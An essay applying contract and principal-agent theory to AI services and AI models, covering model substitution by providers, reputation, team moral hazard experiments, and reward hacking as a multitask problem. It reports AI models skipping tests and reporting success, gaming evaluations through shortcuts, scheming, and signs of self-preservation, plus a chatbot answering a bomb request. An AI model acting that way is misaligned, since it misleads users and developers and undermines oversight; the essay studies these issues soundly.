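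When a contract pays only the minimum, a much smaller trick is enough to make the weak model more profitable for the provider. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose longer answers raise the weak model's pass rate from 60 to 65 percent and don't help the strong model. At a payment of 0.17, the provider then earns 0.098 from the weak model and 0.09 from the strong one.

*Adaptive Contracts* acknowledges that a provider could tune a model to write longer answers if pay depended on length. Its own AlpacaEval contract can instead reward very short answers. An honest provider earns about $0.05 per answer, but one that told GPT-4o mini to keep every answer under 250 characters would earn more even if only 10 percent of its answers beat the reference. The customer would also have to pay for a $0.30 comparison for every answer.

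According to the paper, tests of program code are much safer because they are hard to pass without writing a correct program. This holds only if the provider hasn't seen the tests and they cover what the customer cares about.

Paying per pass is a linear contract, so Carroll's guarantee protects the customer against models she doesn't know about. If she pays 0.17 per pass, the provider can earn 0.09 from the strong model, so at least 54 percent of the answers will pass. The guarantee does not help her if the provider uses a trick to get the passes.

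### When the models change

The customer also needs F to stay the same throughout the contract, and providers release new models every few weeks. Suppose the weak model improves from a 60 to an 80 percent pass rate while the customer is still paying 0.17. The provider now earns 0.12 from the weak model and 0.09 from the strong one, so it switches to the weak one. The customer would now want the weak model too, unless a pass is worth at least 4.40 to her, but she is paying an average of 0.13 for answers that cost the provider 0.01. A short contract, or one that lets her update the payments as new test results come in, would limit the loss.

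### Customers who can leave at any time

Most AI services let customers stop whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can make both standard contracts fail. A customer who needs one correct answer may pay per pass and leave after the first, so the provider gets one payment whichever model it runs. In the pass-or-fail example, reaching the first pass costs the provider on average 0.06/0.9 ≈ 0.067 with the strong model and 0.01/0.6 ≈ 0.017 with the weak one, so it runs the weak one however large the payment is. The same problem can arise with real models. On one coding leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 percent of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 percent, but Opus cost more than three times as much.

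If the number of answers is fixed in advance, the contract with the smallest expected payment pays only when every answer passes. But if the customer instead leaves after the first failure, that contract never pays, so the provider again runs the weak model.

Velasevic and colleagues replace both contracts with one based on a running score. The score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of the weak model to the strong one. In the example, a pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and a failure by 0.4/0.1 = 4. When the customer leaves, she pays a fixed amount if the score is 1 or less, so the provider needs four passes to make up for one failure. They prove that this contract requires the smallest budget of any that works no matter what rule the customer uses to decide when to leave. The budget is again a cost difference divided by a total variation distance, now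 for the leaving rule that makes this quotient largest.

A customer who doesn't know F can keep a similar score using only the quality level the provider has promised. She can design the score so that a provider that keeps its promise goes unpaid at most, say, 5 percent of the time, no matter when she leaves. But she still needs to know something about the models to work out how large the payment must be.

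The theory covers only one weak alternative model. In a test on leaderboard data, a contract designed to make the provider prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred the provider from using any other Claude model listed. In simulations, however, such a contract sometimes failed to deter the provider from using a model that was both less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

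### Who sets the price

In all these papers the customer writes the contract, but most AI customers accept a posted price. *Adaptive Contracts* replies that businesses buy a substantial share of AI services and have more leverage than consumers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, expect that if a few companies dominate the market, only customers with enough market power can negotiate payment by results. But they think such pricing could spread because customers like it. Several prominent providers already promote it, and Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses suggests one fee for each candidate an AI recruiter successfully screens and another for each hire.

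A provider with all the bargaining power could still offer a contract that gives it an incentive to use the strong model. It prefers the strong model at any payment per pass above 0.17, so a payment of 0.40 works as well as 0.17 and leaves the provider with more of the surplus. It might offer such a contract because customers who expect the weak model will pay only what the weak model is worth to them.

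Closer checking can raise or lower a provider's profit. In the AlpacaEval study, the customer orders GPT-4o only if she can inspect answers, so inspection gives the provider a profitable sale it would otherwise miss. In the SWE-bench study, a longer second round of tests generally lowers the provider's profit because the provider can cheat less.

### Reputation instead of a contract

A provider that charges a flat price may still run the strong model to keep its customers. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model services that buy answers from AI models, check them where the customer can't see, and resell them. A customer who gets a false answer leaves for good. If future business is worth nothing to the seller, it doesn't check. Otherwise, it checks as long as the cost is no more than the value of keeping the customer times the reduction in the risk of losing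 her. Each sale must therefore bring in some profit, because otherwise the seller would have no financial reason to keep the customer.

Reputation can also work in the first example. Suppose the customer leaves after one failed answer, and the provider values profit from the next answer at 95 percent of profit from the current one. A flat price of about 0.085 is then enough to keep the provider running the strong model, whereas paying per pass costs her 0.15 on average. Reputation is cheaper than paying per pass as long as the provider values the next answer's profit at more than about 69 percent of the current one's.

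That price depends on customers noticing every failure and always leaving. With a 90 percent pass rate, an honest provider would lose each customer after about ten answers. More forgiving customers give the provider less reason to run the strong model.

Ratings have similar problems. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where AI agents sell goods. The marketplace can't check the sellers' claims and has to rely on customers' complaints. Some complaints are mistaken, so penalising every complaint also hurts honest sellers. The simulation assumes that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so a highly rated seller's lies are less likely to be reported than a newcomer's. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the normal level of complaints and penalise the rest more heavily when a seller's rating is high. The marketplace has to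 guess how much more heavily, because it can't tell how many lies go unreported. If customers of AI providers behave in the same way, a well-known provider could reduce quality for longer than an obscure one before its reputation suffered.

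## Hidden effort by the AI model itself

A provider can run exactly the model a customer ordered, at the effort she paid for, and still deliver careless work. The model might skip a check, stop at its first attempt or leave a failed step out of its report. AI models now often work for hours on their own, searching for documents, writing files and running programs. The model itself therefore resembles the agent in a hidden-action contract, though some parts of the contract fit this case better than others. The principal is the model's developer, its user or another AI system that gave it the task.

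### What the parts of the contract become

A computer can record nearly everything a model writes and every program it runs, so the model's actions are hidden mainly because checking them takes too long. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) list three obstacles to checking. A supervising model doesn't have access to everything its helper models have read. Researchers can read a model's parameters but can rarely tell from them why it acted as it did. And a model's explanation of an answer may not match the computation that produced it. They add that if checking everything took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate the work.

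Some hidden actions don't save effort. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb instead of refusing. The company running the chatbot may not see this happen, but the chatbot saves no effort by answering.

The closest thing an AI model has to a payment is the reward in training. The developer's software scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A repairer works carefully because he expects a bonus, whereas a model in use normally gets no further reward and behaves in ways that were rewarded during training.

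Rewards of this kind also cost the developer nothing. If the web designer were a model in training, the client could score a hit at 300 instead of 3, give failures a negative score, and ignore whether he would accept the job. She would not have to pay him rent or compensate him for risk, so the theory of how to pay as little as possible is of little use to her. But her scores must still make the intended action earn more than any alternative, which is possible only if the outcomes she records depend on the action. A developer whose tests give careful and careless code the same results has the same problem as the client who recorded only whether a website appeared.

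The cost of effort is harder to identify. Tokens cost the provider money and take the user's time, but it is unclear in what sense they are a cost to the model, and some economists assume that AI never shirks. A developer can create a cost, however, by deducting points for long answers. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 0.01 for every thousand tokens. A check that takes 5,000 tokens and raises the chance of passing from 90 to 93 percent gains 0.03 points on average but loses 0.05. Training then favours skipping the check, even if a failure would cost the user far more than the tokens.

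A training process that increases rewards doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues rewards or maximises anything else. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers train AI systems to maximise something, such as the chance of winning a game of Go, and that economists describe people as maximisers too. But it warns that machine learning leaves a system's goals opaque, so its behaviour can depart from what economic theory predicts.

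### Withheld effort, inability and learned short cuts

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug and run every test, and the model runs one test and reports success. It may have been able to run them all but held back, or it may have been unable to, perhaps because it lost track of the instruction. Or the graders in training may have checked only whether reports sounded complete, so the model learned to write them that way.

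Only the first explanation is shirking in the ordinary sense. In the third, the developer got the wrong behavior because it rewarded that behavior, as did the company whose salesman hid his best months.

Inability can also look like low effort. A model may submit its first attempt at a research task because it can't recognise a better answer, and so has little reason to try again. A user could test this by asking for several attempts and having the model choose the best. If it often picks a worse one, poor judgment may explain why it stopped at the first.

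If a reminder gets the model to run every test, it was able to do so all along. It is harder to tell whether the model skipped tests after weighing costs and benefits or out of a fixed habit. In the first case, it should respond when the user changes the cost of testing or the chance of an inspection, whereas a habit should continue until the developer retrains the model. The remedy depends on the explanation, because random inspections deter an agent that takes them into account but change a habit only if the developer uses the results in training.

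### Effort that benefits the rest of the team

AI models increasingly work in groups, where one model's checking mostly helps another. Holmström analysed the human version in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose two repairers look after one machine and split the proceeds equally. Extra care by either adds 60 to the proceeds and costs him 40. The care is worth taking, but he receives only 30 of the 60, so he doesn't take it. In symbols, effort that adds ΔY to the team's output and costs its supplier c is worthwhile for the group but not for him when

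αΔY < c < ΔY,

where α is his share.

Giving one repairer three quarters of the proceeds would make his effort worthwhile but leave his colleague with an even weaker incentive. Holmström showed more generally that when effort is hidden and team members divide exactly what they produce, there is usually no sharing rule that gets the best effort from everyone. The team needs monitoring, penalties or an outsider who can keep part of the proceeds.

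A developer who trains a team of models doesn't face this limit, because rewards are free and she can credit every member with the team's whole result. But that result is still a noisy measure of each member's effort. In a team of ten, one member's extra check rarely changes the result, so training may take a long time to reinforce it.

### A game with a price on helping

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game around Holmström's condition. Two agents each have to choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The game runs as follows:

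1. Each agent either answers an easy question of its own, which is worth 0.35, or pays a cost k to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe. Malenfant calls the second choice a query.
2. An agent that has made a query can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent picks an option. It earns 0.15 for picking its best safe option, and both earn a further 0.50 if both do so.

In the main version, the option that looks best is always the unsafe one, so an agent that gets no warning and takes the obvious choice gets it wrong. With k at 0.10 and everything else going smoothly, an agent earns:

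| | other agent queries | other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| it queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| it answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query, but querying is worthwhile for an agent only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the other will query too. At costs between 0.15 and 0.30, both would still be better off if both queried, but each would gain by leaving the querying to the other.

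GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, kept cooperating in that range. It queried 99 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4 percent at 0.40. It seems to have switched to not querying when joint querying stopped being better than no querying, at a cost well above the one where a self-interested agent would have stopped.

Other models failed for reasons unrelated to incentives. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, queried 78 percent of the time, but only 9 percent of the opportunities to pass on information led to the right choice. Mistral NeMo gave usable answers only 7 percent of the time. The teams' results were zero in both cases, so anyone who looked only at those results might have mistaken incompetence for shirking.

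### The predicted boundary

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script that always did its part. A query then guaranteed team success, and skipping it guaranteed failure. Team success was worth 1 in total, of which the tested model got a share α. It earned 0.15 for its own choice in either case, so a query paid 0.15 + α − k and its own question paid 0.15 + 0.35. The model therefore gained by querying only if

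α ≥ 0.35 + k.

Making a query benefited the group at every cost tested, because it added at least 1 to the total and cost at most 0.75, including the 0.35 forgone. Holmström's condition holds below the boundary.

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of share and query cost, with 45 decisions for each. The table shows how often each model queried when querying would lose it 0.05, make no difference or gain it 0.05, and how often it queried across all the cases where querying would lose it anything. The error is the average distance, over nine query costs, between the predicted boundary and the share at which the model began to query more than half the time.

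| | loses 0.05 | no difference | gains 0.05 | all losing cases | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 67% | 79% | 99% | 70% | none |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 98% | none |

The first two models follow the prediction almost perfectly. The difference between their errors doesn't measure how well they calculate, because the nearest shares tested were 0.05 above and below the boundary, so the estimate mostly reflects how a model breaks ties. When querying made no difference, Sol usually queried and Nemotron usually didn't.

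The error for Opus is more misleading because Opus switched close to the boundary but still queried about 59 percent of the time when a query would lose it more than 0.05. A fixed cost of querying can't explain why it was more willing to accept a large loss than a small one. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time in every case, so they have no boundary to measure.

These three models correctly answered every test question about which choice paid more, so they had not misread the payoffs. In their one-line reasons for their decisions, they often wrote that a query would earn less and then gave priority to protecting the other agent. In one case, Fable wrote that it would not trade the other agent's safety "for a tiny private gain".

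Fable behaved very differently in the original game, where the other agent was not a script. It queried 56 percent of the time when queries were free, 6 percent at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Its behaviour in the scripted game did not carry over to this closely related game, although Malenfant describes it as a stable strategy of putting safety first. One difference between the games is that skipping the query in the scripted game was certain to cause an unsafe choice.

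### A short cut that looked like teamwork

Malenfant also used an automatic method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score in the game. With the new instructions, Muse's team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its queries fell from 51 percent to almost none. The new instructions exploited the fact that the best-looking option was always unsafe, so an agent could take the second-best and skip the work.

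When Malenfant changed the game so that an option's appearance was unrelated to whether it was unsafe, success under the same instructions fell to 12.5 percent. When the worst-looking option was the unsafe one, success fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89 and 100 percent of the time in these two versions, respectively. Skipping the query became a fault only after the game changed, because in the original game it was an efficient way to get the right answer.

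A second method scored instructions on sets of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, and counted the worst result in each set. Muse then queried every time and succeeded in all three versions. But rewarding visible effort can also produce unnecessary effort. In the third version the best-looking option was already safe, so most queries achieved nothing.

### What payoffs in a prompt can show

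The laboratory experiments paid students real money, so working left an agent with less unless the contract made up for it. A model that reads "this action costs you 0.10" loses nothing by taking it. Malenfant's test shows that some models can work out a stated payoff and act on it precisely, as instructed. It can't show that Sol is selfish or that Fable makes sacrifices, because neither had anything at stake.

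The stated reasons are also weak evidence of the models' motives. The prompt called for a line from each model with a check of the payoffs and a check of safety or format, which encouraged the models to mention safety.

The results still suggest that if a developer tells a team of models to minimise their own costs, Sol and Nemotron may do so to the group's detriment. The same instruction may have little effect on Fable in one task and a large effect in another. To test for shirking, a researcher would need a cost that exists outside the prompt, such as a penalty on tokens during training, and would then have to check whether the model cut back on work that it could do and that the user wanted.

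The same caution applies to Kirshner, Pan and Wu's *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025), in which language models play both sides of a moral hazard game. According to Malenfant's summary, the models acting as principals could choose incentive, trust or bonus contracts, and preferred enforceable incentive contracts to those based on trust. More deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theoretical prediction. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, people who could use an unenforceable bonus did so in about nine contracts in ten. The models may be more self-interested than people, or they may have recognised the problem from textbooks and given the standard answer.

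### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

An AI model may neglect the parts of a job that training doesn't reward, just as teachers paid by test scores may neglect the rest of their work in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI and argues that reward hacking follows from any evaluation that covers fewer qualities than the principal cares about.

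In Wang and Huang's model, each quality i has a true value w_i, and each quality that the evaluation covers also has a reward r_i. The AI system divides a fixed computation budget as if it gave covered qualities a weight of λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and the others a weight of (1 − λ)w_i. λ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang propose checking whether the system's choices under different budgets are consistent enough for some objective to fit them all, rather than assuming that it literally maximises one.

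Suppose a coding model divides 100 units of computation between correctness, which tests measure, and readability, which they don't. Each has a value of 1, but only correctness earns a reward, also of 1. Let λ be 1/2, and let the quality of each be the square root of the units it receives. The model then gives correctness a weight of 1 and readability a weight of 1/2, so it puts 80 units into correctness and 20 into readability. The total value is about 5 percent lower than under an even split, which would be best.

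The general proof works the same way. Uncovered qualities have the lowest weight relative to their true value, so they never get more than their ideal share of the budget, and the allocation is worse than the ideal one.

The model always uses its 100 units, so the theory describes misdirected effort and can't explain why a model would stop early. It also assumes that work on one quality doesn't improve the others. If practice on hard tests also taught the coding model to organise its programs, readability could improve without being rewarded. Because λ is above zero, the theory assumes from the start that the evaluation has some influence beyond what the principal values.

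Wang and Huang's distortion index divides each quality's weight by its true value. To tell whether a covered quality gets too little effort, a developer needs to compare its index with those of the other qualities. Wang and Huang wrongly state that an index below 1 is enough to show this. If the reward for correctness were 0.9, its index would be 0.95, but it would still get about 78 units of effort, far more than the ideal 50.

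They also argue that reward hacking grows without limit as an AI system gets more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Suppose every tool and every pair adds one quality, while evaluators can cover three qualities per tool. With the same numbers as before, the loss depends on how the reward changes:

| tools | qualities | covered | loss if the reward per covered quality stays at 1 | loss if total reward equals total value |
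|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 30 | 5% | 9% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 300 | 2% | 55% |

The loss shrinks in the fourth column because the system has so few rewarded qualities to favour. In the last column, all the reward depends on a few qualities, so the system shifts computation to them from everything else. Lower coverage is therefore dangerous mainly when the reward also becomes more concentrated, and Wang and Huang's assumptions don't guarantee that it will.

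### Models that supervise other models

Rauba and colleagues want researchers to treat every system in which one AI model delegates to others as a principal-agent problem. Their main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its principal doesn't share. They classify scheming as moral hazard if the model is already working against its principal, and as adverse selection if it behaves well until it has been given more freedom, because it is concealing what type of model it is.

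The distinction is useful because checking the work more closely helps with the first case, while better tests before release help with the second. But Rauba and colleagues admit that it depends on when the contract begins, and that "contract" is not well defined for a language model. They suggest treating public release as the moment of signing, but that date is of little use for a helper that another model starts and shuts down within a minute.

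They also say that custom rewards in training can't be the whole solution, because models trained that way have still shown signs of self-preservation in tests. They propose adapting reputations, audits and tournaments instead. But reputation disciplines sellers who want future customers, and it is not obvious what a good reputation would offer a model. Recommending a particular mechanism would require evidence about what models respond to.

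### Objections to the analogy

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) respond to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that the literature gives little reason to expect AI agents to extract enormous rents. They raise several objections and conclude that the literature provides little evidence either way.

One objection is that AI systems work without pay. Carlier and Davidson think this matters little, because computing power could replace wages in the model. Their reply works only for systems that behave as if they wanted computing power. For other systems, training reward is a better substitute for wages, but it removes the rents that Hanson's argument is about.

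Carlier and Davidson consider it a more serious problem that the agent may be more capable than the principal. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every available action. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an example loosely based on one in a book by Stuart Russell. In the example, a principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture carbon, and overlooks a chemical reaction that would reduce carbon dioxide but kill everyone. Garrett replied that a model of this situation is easy to write down. But the principal can't use such a model to find out whether she has overlooked something.

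Carroll's theorem on linear contracts is a partial answer because it allows for unknown actions. Paying the agent a share of the reward guarantees the principal a minimum payoff, but only because the theorem assumes that the worst possible outcome is worth zero to her. If an unknown action could cause a disaster, she would lose that guarantee.

The standard model also assumes that someone can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson argue that people would promptly notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using the systems. But people might not notice promptly if the systems' actions are hidden. Even a well-enforced contract covers only the job itself. If an AI system used what it gained from one job to cause harm later, the loss would not appear in any calculation of its rent.

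According to Kaltenpoth and Müller, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) treats misspecified rewards, caused by incomplete information, as a fundamental problem and suggests bringing human decisions into the process. In the standard model, the principal knows what each outcome is worth, and her only difficulty is that she can't see the action. But an AI developer often can't write down everything she wants, so a model could do the wrong thing even if she could see everything it did.

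Contracts between people have gaps too, but law and custom fill in much of what is missing. A repairer knows without being told that he shouldn't take parts from the machine next door. A model can learn many of these unwritten rules from human writing, and a developer can have people judge the cases that her rules don't cover. If those people can't see enough of the work to judge it, the developer again has a hidden-action problem.
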